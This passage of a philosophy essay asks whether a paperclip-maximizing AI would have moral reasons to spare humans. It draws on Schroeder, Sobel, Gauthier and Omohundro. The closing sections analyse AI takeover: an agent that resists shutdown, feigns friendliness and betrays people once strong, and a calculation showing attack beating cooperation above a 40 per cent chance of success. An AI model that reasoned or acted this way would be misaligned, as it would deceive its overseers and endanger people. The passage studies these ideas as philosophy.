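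This is promising for people near the maximizer. A desire for paperclips is at least as idiosyncratic as a dislike of Katie. If the maximizer's only reason to discount Katie's need is that attending to it would mean fewer paperclips, that reason also seems to be of the wrong kind.

### Whether to dismantle a city

Suppose the maximizer is deciding whether to dismantle a city. It has a reason to do so because the city is full of steel, and a reason to spare the city because its residents could sell the maximizer wire. Neither set of reasons is empty, so we have to apply Recursion and look for reasons, shared by all agents, to place more weight on one side.

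| Are there shared reasons to place more weight on the residents? | Are there shared reasons to place more weight on the steel? | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The reason to spare the city is weightier |
| No | Yes | The reason to dismantle it is weightier |
| Yes | Yes | Repeat the comparison with these further reasons |
| No | No | Neither is weightier |

In the first case, the maximizer ought to spare the city even though it would get more than twice as many paperclips by dismantling it. No view that accepted Proportionalism could give this result. But the rule doesn't establish that the first case holds, and there are two grounds for doubting that it does. Both are inferences from the rule and Schroeder's definition of a reason, and neither is among Evers's objections.

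Placing weight on something is itself an action, so a reason to do it needs a desire to explain it. If every agent has a reason to place more weight on the residents, the maximizer must have it too, so placing more weight on them must promote there being as many paperclips as possible. It does if it leads the maximizer to trade when it would otherwise have stood idle. But if the maximizer would otherwise have dismantled the city, trading leaves it with 50 fewer units, and that is the situation in which the residents need protection. So we seem to need the overdetermination hypothesis again, this time to explain reasons for placing weight.

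The other is that reasons to gather resources are among the most likely to be shared by everyone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the closely related claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. If steel and energy are useful for nearly any purpose, nearly every agent has a reason to take seriously any opportunity to get them. The city's steel, as a consideration, then gains weight from a reason of the right kind, which puts us in the third row of the table, or possibly the second. In the third row we have to ask what shared reasons there are to place weight on *those* reasons, and usefulness for nearly any purpose seems to be a consideration at that level too. Tom Grabit's case comes to an end because we run out of relatives and liars, but it isn't clear that this one would end.

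This problem arises if there is even one shared reason in favor of the steel. It doesn't require explosion, the more drastic result that everyone has reasons to do everything.

Schroeder might reply that a reason to gather resources isn't shared in the required sense, because Ronnie has a reason to get steel for himself and the maximizer has a reason to get it for itself. But his best example of a shared reason has the same structure, since Mary has a reason to keep *her* beliefs free of error and everyone else has a reason to keep theirs free of error. If he excluded the reason to gather resources on this ground, he would also have to exclude the reason to avoid error.

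A better reply borrows Sharadin's distinction between moderate and extreme resources. Most goals give an agent reason to have some steel, but few give it reason to have a city's worth. Once the maximizer has as much steel as nearly any agent could use, its reasons to care about more come from its peculiar goal and are of the wrong kind, like Ryan's. This would remove the shared support for dismantling the city, but it would not add any for sparing it. We could therefore conclude at most that the case belongs in the last row, where neither reason is weightier and the maximizer may do as it likes.

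### Evers against the rule

Evers thinks the restriction to shared reasons is wrong even for trivial decisions. Suppose he is choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, and likes both. He had chocolate yesterday and enjoys variation, which is an excellent reason to place more weight on his liking for vanilla. But many people don't care about variation, so the reason isn't shared, and under Schroeder's rule it can't count.

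The maximizer would have the same difficulty with ordinary manufacturing decisions. Suppose one machine makes ten paperclips an hour and another makes a million. Surely the maximizer has a weightier reason to switch on the second. But the second machine's higher output matters only to an agent that wants paperclips, so it seems to be a reason of the wrong kind.

This reason might derive from one that all agents share. Perhaps every agent has a reason to place more weight on considerations that favour getting more of whatever it wants. This would give the right answer about the machines and about vanilla. But it would also bring back half of Proportionalism, because a reason's weight would again depend on how well the action promotes the agent's desire, and the proposal would favour dismantling the city.

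Evers also points out that one can describe what an agent is doing in many ways. Someone choosing an ice cream is deliberating, and is also deliberating about ice cream. If Schroeder is right, everyone who deliberates shares certain reasons, but people choosing ice cream may share others, and Schroeder's account doesn't determine which description to use. The maximizer's reasons of the right kind are those it shares with Ronnie and Katie if we describe it as deciding what to do, but those it shares with scrap dealers if we describe it as deciding where to get steel. The reasons it shares with scrap dealers are more likely to concern purity and transport than the people who live in the buildings.

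The comparison with chess is weak for a related reason. Chess has rules and an objective, so it's clear how playing it could give someone reasons. "Placing weight on reasons" is so general an activity that Evers can't see how engaging in it could favour helping Katie over buying an ice cream. It would help if deliberation had a goal, and he considers the suggestion that the goal is to satisfy most of one's desires. That would give deliberators some guidance, but an agent with only one desire would achieve the goal just by satisfying that desire.

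His next objection is that reasons for an action and reasons to place weight on other reasons aren't neatly separate. He has a reason to go to the opera, but he also has an article to finish. The article could be a reason not to go, or a reason to place less weight on his reason to go. If almost anything can be a reason of the second sort, he sees little ground for excluding Ryan's dislike. Similarly, in the city example, the deaths that taking the steel would cause could be a reason for the maximizer to leave it, or a reason to place less weight on the steel's usefulness. Schroeder's rule treats these two kinds of reason quite differently.

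Finally, Evers finds Recursion uninformative. Discovering Tim makes what you saw less weighty but not worthless, as also discovering Tam shows. So a reason can remain weightier than its opponent even when something counts against it, and we can't tell which is weightier merely by continuing until no such considerations remain. Evers concludes that we would need to know the reasons' weights before we could apply the rule meant to explain them.

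That last step seems too strong. To apply Base we need to know only whether there are any reasons of a certain sort, and that depends on facts about desires and promotion, which don't presuppose any weights. But the observation behind the step is still damaging. Base is all or nothing, so one slight reason to favour A, if it's unopposed, makes A weightier than B. Depending on whether it favoured the residents or the steel, a single unopposed reason would either protect the residents from any number of paperclips or doom them, and it's hard to believe that one slight reason could settle so much.

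### Forty-nine per cent and fifty-one

In his review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sobel argues that other parts of Schroeder's theory already commit Schroeder to most of Proportionalism, which leaves very little for Schroeder's rule to determine. He doesn't assess the rule itself. He splits Proportionalism into two halves and begins with the one about promotion.

Suppose you already have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want. Action A would make the chance 49 per cent, and action B would make it 51 per cent. On Schroeder's account of promotion, your desire gives you no reason to do A and some reason to do B. By Base, some reason outweighs no reason, so you have more reason to do B, the action that better promotes your desire. The same is true of any two actions that promote a desire to different degrees, because the background probability could always fall between the probabilities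 they would produce.

Schroeder could say that this holds only when the background probability falls between them, and that otherwise A might be weightier. Sobel finds this deeply counterintuitive, because how likely you were to succeed anyway seems to have nothing to do with whether A is better than B.

Suppose, in the factory case, that an automatic mine would yield an expected 60 units if the maximizer did nothing, and that the maximizer would have to close the mine to trade with the humans or dismantle their cities. Trading yields 40, so the maximizer has no reason to trade. Dismantling yields 90, so it has a reason to dismantle, which is automatically weightier because there is no reason to trade. Without the mine, doing nothing would yield only 10, and the maximizer would again have a reason to trade. Unless losing the mine could make that reason weightier than the reason to dismantle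 the cities, the reason to dismantle is weightier with or without the mine.

Sobel's argument relies on Schroeder's baseline, which Schroeder has since come to doubt. But if promotion is contrastive, we don't need the mine. The maximizer then has a reason to dismantle the cities rather than trade and no reason to trade rather than dismantle them, and some reason outweighs none. The argument shows only that the better an action promotes the agent's one desire, the weightier the reason for it, not that weight is strictly proportional to promotion. The weaker claim is enough for the reason to dismantle the cities to outweigh the reason to trade.

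Sobel supports the half of Proportionalism that concerns strength of desire by distinguishing simply wanting p from preferring p to q. Simply wanting p, which he takes to mean preferring p to not-p, divides options into those you have some reason to pursue and those you have none to pursue, without ranking them. But a preference for p over q can hardly give you reasons at all unless it gives you more reason to pursue p. Schroeder analyses desire by what strikes an agent as important and moves it to act, and Sobel thinks preferences explain this much better than simple wants do. Someone may want not to die and want not to be waterboarded, but these wants don't explain why she would accept waterboarding to avoid death. If Humeans should start from preferences, their theory includes the strength of desires from the outset.

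Sobel's argument applies to the maximizer even though it has only one desire, which seemed to make the strength of that desire irrelevant. The goal "that there be as many paperclips as possible" ranks every outcome by the number of paperclips in it, so it already has the structure of a preference. Someone who says that this goal gives the maximizer reasons, but that 90 units give it no more reason than 40, seems to have misunderstood the goal.

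### Very small reasons

Schroeder meant his treatment of very small reasons to deal with Lucille and Margaret, and one might hope to use it for Katie too. He argues that "there is a reason for you to eat your car" sounds false partly because people normally mention only reasons worth considering. He adds that, since there are far more poor reasons than good ones, saying only that there is *some* reason tells us almost nothing unless the speaker has a good one in mind. Schroeder relies here on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as their purposes require.

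Schroeder imagines God listing all the pros and cons of an action. The list might be infinitely long, and only the top would be worth our attention, but the entries at the bottom would still be reasons.

Claims about the maximizer's reasons can strike us in the same way as the claim about the car. "It has a reason to rescue the retired poet" sounds false. It sounds a little better if we add "because she might vote for a railway to the steelworks", and better still if we add that this is about as poor as reasons get. If rescuing her really would raise the expected number of paperclips, however slightly, we may have been wrong to think there was no reason at all. But this defence concedes that the reason is negligible. That concession makes it a good defence of Aunt Margaret's reason to build a spacecraft but a poor defence of a moral reason, which has to be among the weightiest.

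The explanation also works only for reasons that really do have little weight. Under Proportionalism, Lucille's reason to stake out victims is weighty, and so is the maximizer's reason to dismantle a city. Schroeder therefore needs an account on which Lucille's reason has very little weight, even though she wants nothing more than to be an axe-murderer. The account must also give her reason not to kill a lot of weight, even though it hardly serves her desires. Both results have to come from shared reasons to place weight, and we have found it hard to identify any that favour people.

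Gregory doesn't discuss Schroeder's account of weight, but he adds a test to his complaint about the road to his workplace. A real reason should be able to make an action intelligible by itself when nothing counts against the action, and the road could never make sense of someone's making friends in this way. Katie's need does well on this test as a reason for Ronnie, since "He lifted the shelf because she was trapped" needs no further explanation. The same sentence about an agent that wants only paperclips is baffling until we learn that Katie operates a wire mill, which suggests that her need is at most part of the agent's reason.

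### Weak reasons to destroy humanity

The reasons that worry Bostrom are ones nearly every agent shares, so it might be good news for people if such reasons are weak. In a footnote, Sharadin suggests that convergent reasons to do dangerous things are likely to be very weak, "potentially maximally weak", and refers to a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* He adds elsewhere that agents who always have a reason to acquire extreme resources shouldn't be expected to do so regularly if they usually have strong enough reasons to do something else. He thinks they may well have strong reasons to settle for moderate resources.

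This corrects any argument that moves from "every agent has a reason to do it" to "every agent will do it". It is also a problem for Schroeder, because a similar explanation is supposed to show why all agents share moral reasons. If being useful for nearly any goal gives an agent only a weak reason to take over a city, it can hardly give the agent a strong reason to protect one.

Schroeder's view is less reassuring about the maximizer itself. The maximizer makes paperclips from steel, so its reason to take the city's steel isn't merely one it shares with nearly everyone. And even a weak reason is enough to decide what an agent ought to do when the opposing reasons are weaker. Ronnie might have a weak reason to seize a city but many stronger reasons to do other things, whereas the maximizer has stronger reasons to do something else only if that would produce more paperclips.

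### Weight and motivation

Anyone who wants to find a weighty reason for the maximizer to respect humans therefore faces a dilemma. If the weight of a reason depends on the desire that explains it, the maximizer's weightiest reasons will be to do whatever yields the most paperclips. It will have weighty reasons to respect humans only when respecting them is the best way to get paperclips, and we can't count on that.

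If the weight doesn't depend on that desire, it could favour the residents of the city, but it needn't affect what the maximizer does. Schroeder says that a weightier reason is one that ought to carry more weight, whether or not it does. The maximizer could correctly conclude that Schroeder's rule favours sparing the city, and still dismantle it. It would then have given the wrong weight to its reasons, much as Ryan does when he ignores Katie. Knowing this would not change what it does, because it wants only more paperclips and could expect fewer if it corrected the mistake.

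Schroeder's theory can consistently allow this, since normative reasons needn't move anyone and people often give their reasons the wrong weight. Still, a desire-based theory was attractive largely because it connected what an agent has reason to do with what that agent cares about. Sobel points out that Schroeder keeps this connection for the existence of reasons but drops it for their weight, an asymmetry Sobel finds hard to understand. Whether Ronnie has a reason depends on what he in fact desires, even if it would be correct for him to desire something else, but the reason's weight depends on how much weight it would be correct to give it, whatever weight he gives it. An opponent who thinks that reasons never depended on desires could reasonably ask what the Humean has gained if desires explain only why the maximizer has a reason to spare the city and don't help show that it ought to.

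Schroeder can't completely separate weight from desire, because the reasons that fix the weights also depend on desires. If placing more weight on people's lives would lead to more paperclips, the maximizer has a reason to do it and will be moved to do it, but only as long as it has that effect. If it wouldn't, the maximizer has no reason to do it, and the reason to place weight on people's lives is not one that every agent has. We could still say that everyone in some narrower group, such as human beings or moral agents, shares the reason, and let that group's reasons fix the weights. But the maximizer would be outside that group, so we would need a separate argument that those weights applied to it.

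## Whether shared moral reasons depend on having many desires

The maximizer has one desire and Ronnie has thousands, so it is natural to think that the maximizer lacks moral reasons because it wants so little. If it also wanted to dance, see the sea and have friends, perhaps one of these desires would give it a reason to lift the shelf off Katie, whatever happened to the supply of wire. Whether this is right depends on which of two claims explains why everyone has a reason to help her:

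- *Breadth.* Every possible desire, or nearly every one, supports helping Katie.
- *Number.* Perhaps few desires support helping Katie, but each agent has so many that at least one of them does.

If breadth is true, a single desire is enough to give an agent a reason to help Katie. If only number is true, an agent with one desire has that reason only if the desire is among the few that support it.

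The overdetermination hypothesis says that virtually any desire would explain a shared moral reason. Schroeder now prefers the weaker claim that every agent has some desire or other that explains the reason. This weaker claim would follow from the overdetermination hypothesis, but it could also be true because agents want so many things. The two claims are easy to confuse when we think about people like Ronnie, because either would give him a reason to help Katie.

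### One desire and fifty

An invented calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that each desire has a 5 per cent chance of supporting help for Katie. Suppose also that these chances are independent, so that whether one of an agent's desires supports helping her makes no difference to how likely the others are to support it. If *r* is the chance for each desire and *n* is the number of desires, the chance that none of them supports helping her is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

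1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Number of desires | Chance that at least one supports helping Katie, if *r* is 5 per cent | The same chance if every desire supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

Almost everything in the middle column depends on how many desires the agent has, but in the last column it matters only whether the agent has at least one.

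A large *n* makes it likely, but not certain, that an agent has the reason. Among a thousand agents with fifty desires each, we should expect about 77 to have no reason to help Katie. If each agent had a thousand desires, we shouldn't expect to find an exception in the whole human population, but one would still be possible. Having many desires might therefore explain why everyone we are likely to meet has a reason to help Katie, but not why every possible agent must have one.

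The assumption that the desires are independent is also doubtful. Ronnie wants to dance, to go to parties and to have friends. If helping Katie would make people like him more, it would probably serve all three desires, and if nobody would ever hear of it, it might serve none of them. Suppose that his fifty desires fall into five groups of ten, and that the desires in each group either all support helping Katie or all fail to. He then has in effect only five chances, and the probability that he has a reason to help her falls from 92 per cent to 23 per cent. If all fifty desires form a single group, it is 5 per cent, the same as if he had one desire. Having more varied desires makes such a reason more likely, and the number of desires is only a rough guide to their variety.

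The 5 per cent chance applies to a desire about which we know nothing else. But we know what the maximizer wants, and if Katie is the retired poet, it has no other desire that could give it a reason.

### A reason to eat your car

Sobel sums up part of Schroeder's view as the thesis that people have reasons to do a very wide range of things, such as eating their cars for the iron in them. He explains this partly by the number of desires people have, but he thinks it matters more that a great many actions have some tendency to promote each desire.

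The same easy standard of promotion applies to Ronnie and the maximizer, so any remaining difference in how many reasons they have comes from what they want. The maximizer has no use for iron in its diet, so it has no reason to eat a car, but the car's iron is a reason for it to melt the car down.

The formula in this example applies equally to actions other than helping, which is a problem for explaining moral reasons by the number of an agent's desires. If each desire has a 5 per cent chance of supporting some other action, such as leaving Katie under the shelf, an agent with fifty independent desires has a 92 per cent chance of having a reason to do that too. Even at 1 per cent per desire, an agent with a thousand independent desires is almost certain to have such a reason. So an agent that wants enough different things will have some reason to do nearly anything, which falls short of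 McPherson's explosion but gives Katie little more protection.

Sobel sees a further problem for agents with many desires. On Schroeder's analysis, a desire makes whatever would promote its object salient and motivating. If almost every option promotes something Ronnie wants, almost every option should be salient to him and motivate him, but they can't all be salient at once. Schroeder might reply that Ronnie's desires compete for his attention, so he notices only the most striking considerations. This seems reasonable when the option is eating a car. But if Katie's need is a reason for Ronnie only because it is remotely connected to one of his many desires, he will probably overlook it too.

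A reason might instead be weightier when it serves more desires. Schroeder says that the coffee in the lounge is a reason for Susan "twice over", because it serves two of her desires. If each desire added some weight, Ronnie's reason to help Katie could become fairly weighty through many small contributions, but the maximizer's could not. Schroeder can't easily use this idea, because on his view the strength of a desire has nothing to do with why it gives someone a reason, and a reason's weight comes from reasons to place weight on it. It would be strange if an additional weak desire affected a reason's weight but a much stronger desire did not.

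### Losing the only desire

Schroeder wants moral reasons to be more secure than Susan's reason to go to the lounge. Evers distinguishes several features that Schroeder thinks moral reasons have. Everyone has them, and this doesn't seem to be an accident, as it would be if the only people around happened to value Katie's welfare. A reason has *weak modal status* if it doesn't depend on anyone's contingent desires, meaning desires they might not have had. It has *strong modal status* if, for every desire, the agent would still have the reason without that desire.

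If Velleman is right that there is some desire every agent must have, a reason that rested on it would have weak modal status, because it would not depend on a contingent desire. But it would not have strong modal status, because it would still depend on that one desire. Schroeder thinks the overdetermination hypothesis has an advantage over Velleman's because it can explain strong modal status and Velleman's can't.

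In a footnote, McPherson points out that strong modal status requires more than one supporting desire. If an agent's reason must survive the loss of any particular desire, helping Katie has to promote at least two of the agent's desires, so that one is left when the other goes. This makes it harder for number alone to explain moral reasons. With fifty independent desires at 5 per cent each, the chance that at least two support helping Katie is

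1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ − *nr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹,

or about 72 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for at least one.

An agent with only one desire has zero chance of having two desires that support the same reason. So by McPherson's test, none of the maximizer's reasons could have strong modal status. This includes its reason to help Katie when she runs the wire mill, and even its reason to avoid false beliefs, which nearly any desire would support. Before we accept this result, we should ask what it means for the maximizer to lose its only desire.

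If we take away the maximizer's desire for paperclips and put nothing in its place, we are left with a machine that wants nothing. If Schroeder is right that such a machine is hardly an agent, there is no longer anyone for whom Katie's need could be a reason. Concluding from this that the maximizer's reason lacks strong modal status seems much too easy a refutation of Schroeder. As long as an agent with one desire is possible, the same argument would show that no reason could both belong to every possible agent and have strong modal status in each of them, even if every conceivable desire supported helping Katie.

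Schroeder could avoid this by considering only desires that an agent could lose and still be an agent. The maximizer has no such desire, so its reason to help Katie would pass the test, but so would every other reason it has, including its reason to bend wire into paperclips. Strong modal status would then not do what it was meant to do, which is distinguish moral reasons from those that depend on a particular interest.

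Alternatively, suppose an engineer replaces the maximizer's desire for paperclips with a desire that there be none. It no longer has a reason to bend wire into paperclips, because that reason depended on the old desire. But if breadth is true, the new desire supports helping Katie just as the old one did, so the agent still has a reason to help her. The same would hold if the new desire were for staples or a tidy beach.

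Replacement seems the better reading for an agent with one goal, because it separates the reasons that depend on paperclips from those that don't. On this reading, the test is whether other desires the agent might have had would support the reason, regardless of how many desires it has at one time. McPherson's requirement still makes sense for Ronnie, who can stop wanting to dance without acquiring a new interest. But if every desire supports helping Katie, Ronnie easily meets the requirement, since he has plenty of other desires.

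Having only one desire doesn't by itself prevent the maximizer from having moral reasons with strong modal status. But breadth appears to be false. The desire for paperclips supports helping Katie only in special circumstances, and the desire for a tidy beach doesn't look more promising.

### Energy, knowledge and security

One might object that the maximizer has many desires. It wants energy for its furnaces, knowledge about ore, protection from anyone who would switch it off, and thousands of more specific things, such as a spare part for a conveyor belt. If these count, perhaps it is as likely as Ronnie to have a desire that supports helping Katie.

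But these aims are Omohundro's drives, which don't require rich or varied final goals. According to Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a post on the website of Omohundro's company, even insect hives and bacteria have these drives. We would not usually say that a bacterium has a wide range of interests just because it avoids poison and looks for food.

Suppose that Katie runs a power station, and that the maximizer would get more electricity if it freed her. If the electricity would lead to more paperclips, the maximizer's desire for paperclips already supports freeing her. If it wouldn't, perhaps because the furnaces are running at full capacity and the power can't be stored, the maximizer doesn't want the electricity. It reasons well about means and ends, so it wants a means only when it expects the means to be useful. In both cases, the aim of getting electricity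 supports helping Katie only if the desire for paperclips does too.

This is why derived aims don't increase *n* in the calculation. The formula applies only if each desire still has its own 5 per cent chance of supporting helping Katie when another desire fails to. If the desire for paperclips fails to support helping her, a derived aim has no chance of doing so independently.

The case would be more difficult if freeing Katie brought in some electricity but used up more steel than the electricity was worth to the maximizer. Freeing her would promote its aim of having electricity, and by Schroeder's definition one desire is enough for a reason. If derived aims count as desires, the maximizer then seems to have a reason to free her even though it would end up with fewer paperclips. But the maximizer wants electricity only as a means to paperclips, so we get this extra reason only by dividing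 one goal into parts and ignoring the loss to the other parts. Dividing the goal this way would also produce extra reasons to harm Katie, who uses electricity herself.

The maximizer's derived aims, such as getting energy and spare parts, don't give it the second desire that McPherson's test requires either. If we removed its desire for paperclips without replacing it, those aims would disappear too, because it would have no use for energy or parts. If it came to want staples instead, it would want energy again, but for making staples.

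Human desires often don't depend on one another in this way. Suppose Ronnie takes up running to become a better dancer and gradually comes to enjoy it. If he then loses interest in dancing, he may still want to run. His desire to run is now independent of his desire to dance and can support reasons that the desire to dance doesn't. A machine that started out wanting only paperclips could similarly come to value knowledge for its own sake. It would then have two final goals and would no longer be the agent we have been discussing.

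### Richer goals and crueller ones

In *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro says that a rational robot whose only goal is to win at chess would behave like a human sociopath fixated on chess. He says that most human beings, by contrast, have "a much richer set of goals", are compassionate and altruistic, and balance narrow goals such as playing chess against broader humanitarian ones.

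This supports the idea that an agent with more goals would have more reason to treat people well, but Omohundro's examples of richer goals are compassion and altruism, and a compassionate agent would of course have a reason to help Katie. An agent as single-minded as the maximizer, whose only desire was that Katie should flourish, would also have an excellent reason to help her. An agent with a thousand desires, each to count the blades of grass on a different lawn, might have no reason to help her unless she was obstructing the count.

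Omohundro also describes giving the chess robot further goals one at a time. To stop it from robbing people at cash machines, we might make it dislike being within ten feet of one. It would still want money for chess, so it might stand ten feet away and rob people there. If we made it averse to stealing money, it might steal something else, and if we made it averse to taking things by force, it might hire other people to do so. The robot now has several final goals instead of one, but its victims are not much better off. Each new goal rules out one way of getting money, but none is a concern for the people it robs.

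Having varied desires can also give an agent reasons against helping. Ryan's dislike of Katie is one example, and Schroeder mentions a similar possibility in a footnote about the party. If Bradley can't stand Ronnie, the fact that there will be dancing and that Ronnie likes to dance may be a reason for Bradley to stay away. The same fact might make a friend of Ronnie's want to come. Even a kind desire can compete with helping Katie. Evers lists the desire to help someone *other* than Katie among the desires that helping her is unlikely to serve, and anyone who acts on that desire may have no time left for her.

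We can add such desires to the invented calculation. Suppose each desire has a 5 per cent chance of supporting help for Katie, a 5 per cent chance of supporting harm to her, and a 90 per cent chance of supporting neither, and that the desires are again independent.

| What the agent's desires support | One desire | Fifty desires |
|---|---|---|
| Helping only | 5% | 7% |
| Harming only | 5% | 7% |
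| Both | 0% | 85% |
| Neither | 90% | 1% |

An agent with fifty desires is much more likely to have a reason to help Katie than an agent with one, but it is also much more likely to have a reason to harm her. The chance that it has a reason to help her and none to harm her rises only from 5 to 7 per cent. The result would be better for Katie if desires supported helping more often than harming, but the argument would then depend on what agents tend to want as well as on how many desires they have.

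People with many desires can still be indifferent to others. Schroeder describes a man called Larry, who left his wife and infant daughter Anne two years ago and doesn't care at all how either of them is doing. The fact that Anne is his daughter still seems to be a reason for Larry to support her. He presumably has many other desires, but supporting Anne need not promote any of them, and some may be why he left. Gaining another desire, such as an interest in wine when he already spends his money on sailing, would probably not help her.

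Some people want others to suffer, which is worse than Larry's indifference. If Ryan hates Katie enough, he may want her pain for its own sake and keep hurting her when he has nothing else to gain, and he could do this even if he also loves music, his children and his garden. The maximizer has no such hatred. It may kill many people for their steel, but it has no reason to hurt anyone unless doing so would produce more paperclips.

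## Cooperating with humans as a means to paperclips

A paperclip maximizer might be easy to live with if people were more useful to it alive than dead. It feels no hatred, so it never harms anyone in anger, and it has no other interest that could lead it to abandon an arrangement that gets it more paperclips. If humans can supply it with wire, retaliate against it and switch it off, its one goal may be enough to make it behave decently.

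Cooperation is a more promising source of reasons to help Katie than any paperclips that she, a retired poet, might help produce after she recovers. Suppose her neighbours at the wire mill would stop supplying an agent that left her under the shelf, and would cut off its electricity if it killed her. The maximizer then has a reason to lift the shelf, even if Katie never does anything for paperclips. Her need helps explain why lifting it would lead to more paperclips, because the neighbours the maximizer depends on care about that need.

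Nearly any other goal would also support cooperating with humans. An agent that wanted staples would need supplies too, and humans could switch it off just as easily. A reason to avoid conflict with people about as powerful as oneself may be the closest thing to a moral reason that almost every desire supports.

### Needing help and giving it

Kant's argument for a duty to help others, as Sharadin reports it, implies that any agent with limited powers has a reason to want to live among helpful people. But wanting others to be helpful isn't the same as having a reason to help them. The maximizer would do best if everyone else were helpful and it never had to be. Kant deals with this in the *Groundwork* by arguing that one couldn't will that nobody ever helped anybody, because one would be giving up help that one might need. But a desire for paperclips doesn't make the maximizer care whether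 it could will its own policy for everyone, only what would happen if it refused. If it leaves Katie under the shelf, people won't stop helping one another, and they won't stop helping the maximizer unless they find out and mind. In a small town they probably would, and refusing might set it back far more than spending a few minutes lifting a shelf, though in a large, anonymous market refusing might not set it back at all.

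### Punishment and trade

The law can give a paperclip maximizer more reason to cooperate by penalizing it if it refuses. Omohundro, who compares his chess robot to a sociopath, cites estimates that sociopaths make up 4 per cent of the population but more than half of those convicted of serious crimes. He thinks that laws and their enforcement usually keep such people from doing harm, and proposes a similar legal structure for autonomous machines. He also wants builders to give the machines cooperative goals, so he doesn't rely on enforcement alone. That seems wise, since enforcement works on human sociopaths largely because each of them is much weaker than the police.

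Punishment also can't deter an agent that expects no better treatment if it behaves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems will be in this position under present law. A company whose AI system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has an incentive to switch off or reprogram its current system. The system has an incentive to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

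Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. They don't think a right not to be switched off would solve the problem, because it makes one side better off only by making the other equally worse off, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems improved. A contract not to destroy one another would also be useless, because the destroyed side couldn't sue. But the two sides could make many small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would benefit both sides, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the long-run gains from trade would make peace the better strategy for both.

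The maximizer could benefit from such bargains, for instance by designing better machinery for the wire mill in exchange for wire. But it would compare peaceful trade with everything it could produce after defeating humans. The gains from trade accumulate over the years, but so would the output of factories on conquered land. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power, and accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

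### Becoming trustworthy

Trading partners can punish only the cheating they find out about, but in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent still benefits from being the sort that keeps its agreements. A *straightforward maximizer*, in his terms, breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair agreements with those it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by cheating. The straightforward maximizer does better out of any given agreement, but people who recognize it won't make agreements with it. Gauthier assumes only that people can tell the two kinds of agent apart better than they would by guessing.

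We can invent some numbers for the paperclip maximizer. Suppose it makes 10 units of paperclips if nobody trusts it, 40 if people trust it and it keeps its agreements, and 60 if people trust it and it cheats. Let *p* be the chance that people trust it if it is trustworthy, and *e* the chance that they mistakenly trust it if it isn't. A trustworthy maximizer can expect 10 + 30*p* units and an untrustworthy one 10 + 50*e*, so being trustworthy is better if and only if

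30*p* > 50*e*.

If people recognise a trustworthy maximizer nine times out of ten and mistake an untrustworthy one for trustworthy three times out of ten, being trustworthy yields 37 units and being untrustworthy yields 25. But if they made that mistake six times out of ten, being untrustworthy would yield 40. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if the maximizer is not too good at deceiving people, and it would presumably get better at deception as it became more intelligent. Gauthier also accepts that a morality founded on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to contribute, so the retired poet would still depend on her neighbours.

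Being disposed to keep its agreements leads to more paperclips, but once people trust the maximizer and it could cheat unnoticed, keeping a particular agreement leads to fewer. By Schroeder's definition, its desire gives it a reason to acquire the disposition but no reason to keep that agreement rather than break it. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it, but many of his critics deny this. The maximizer, as we have described it, takes whatever means it expects to produce the most paperclips, so it would cheat, and anyone who understood it would know this in advance.

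A paperclip maximizer might have to want something other than paperclips to earn people's trust. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which a machine promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the machine gains nothing by paying her. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the machine ends up worse off than if it could have bound itself to pay. It could solve the problem by visibly changing its goals so that it would hate to break its word.

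Miller and colleagues tell a story in which a paperclip maximizer does something similar. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off, and that they won't believe a promise to look after them. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it gives a third of the weight to humanity's flourishing, because people it didn't care about would rightly fear it, and it makes its code easier to read so that others can check it. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

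This is the best outcome we have found for people living near the maximizer, and the desire for paperclips explains all of it. A certain 40 units is better than a one-in-five chance of 100, so an agent that would otherwise probably be shut down should accept goals that require giving up some paperclips. But the agent that spares humanity after this change is no longer a paperclip maximizer. It desires human flourishing, and that desire gives it a reason to help Katie in the ordinary way. The original agent had a reason to become an agent with moral reasons, but having that reason is not the same as having moral reasons.

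It also had that reason only because it was weak and others could check its goals. Miller and colleagues point out that it would have preferred to keep its goals, pretend to be friendly, and betray people once it was strong enough. They expect that an agent that quickly became the most powerful in its environment would not change its goals.

### When attack becomes the better option

Suppose the maximizer keeps its goal and must decide whether to cooperate with humans or attack them. Cooperation yields 40 units, a successful attack yields 100, and a failed attack yields 0 because the humans would destroy the maximizer. Attacking therefore has the higher expected yield when its chance of success is greater than 40 per cent.

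| Chance that an attack succeeds | Expected units from attacking | Units from cooperating | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 40 | Cooperate |
| 39% | 39 | 40 | Cooperate |
| 41% | 41 | 40 | Attack |
| 95% | 95 | 40 | Attack |

The maximizer is slightly stronger in the third row than in the second, and that is enough to make it treat people as raw material at 41 per cent when it treated them as trading partners at 39. Its goal and its beliefs about people don't change, and nobody has wronged it or stopped being useful to it.

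Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI system would turn on us depends mainly on how well it expects to do by cooperating, compared with attacking and winning or attacking and losing. He concludes that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in systems that might defeat humanity but could also fail, because such systems have less chance of winning and less motive to fight.

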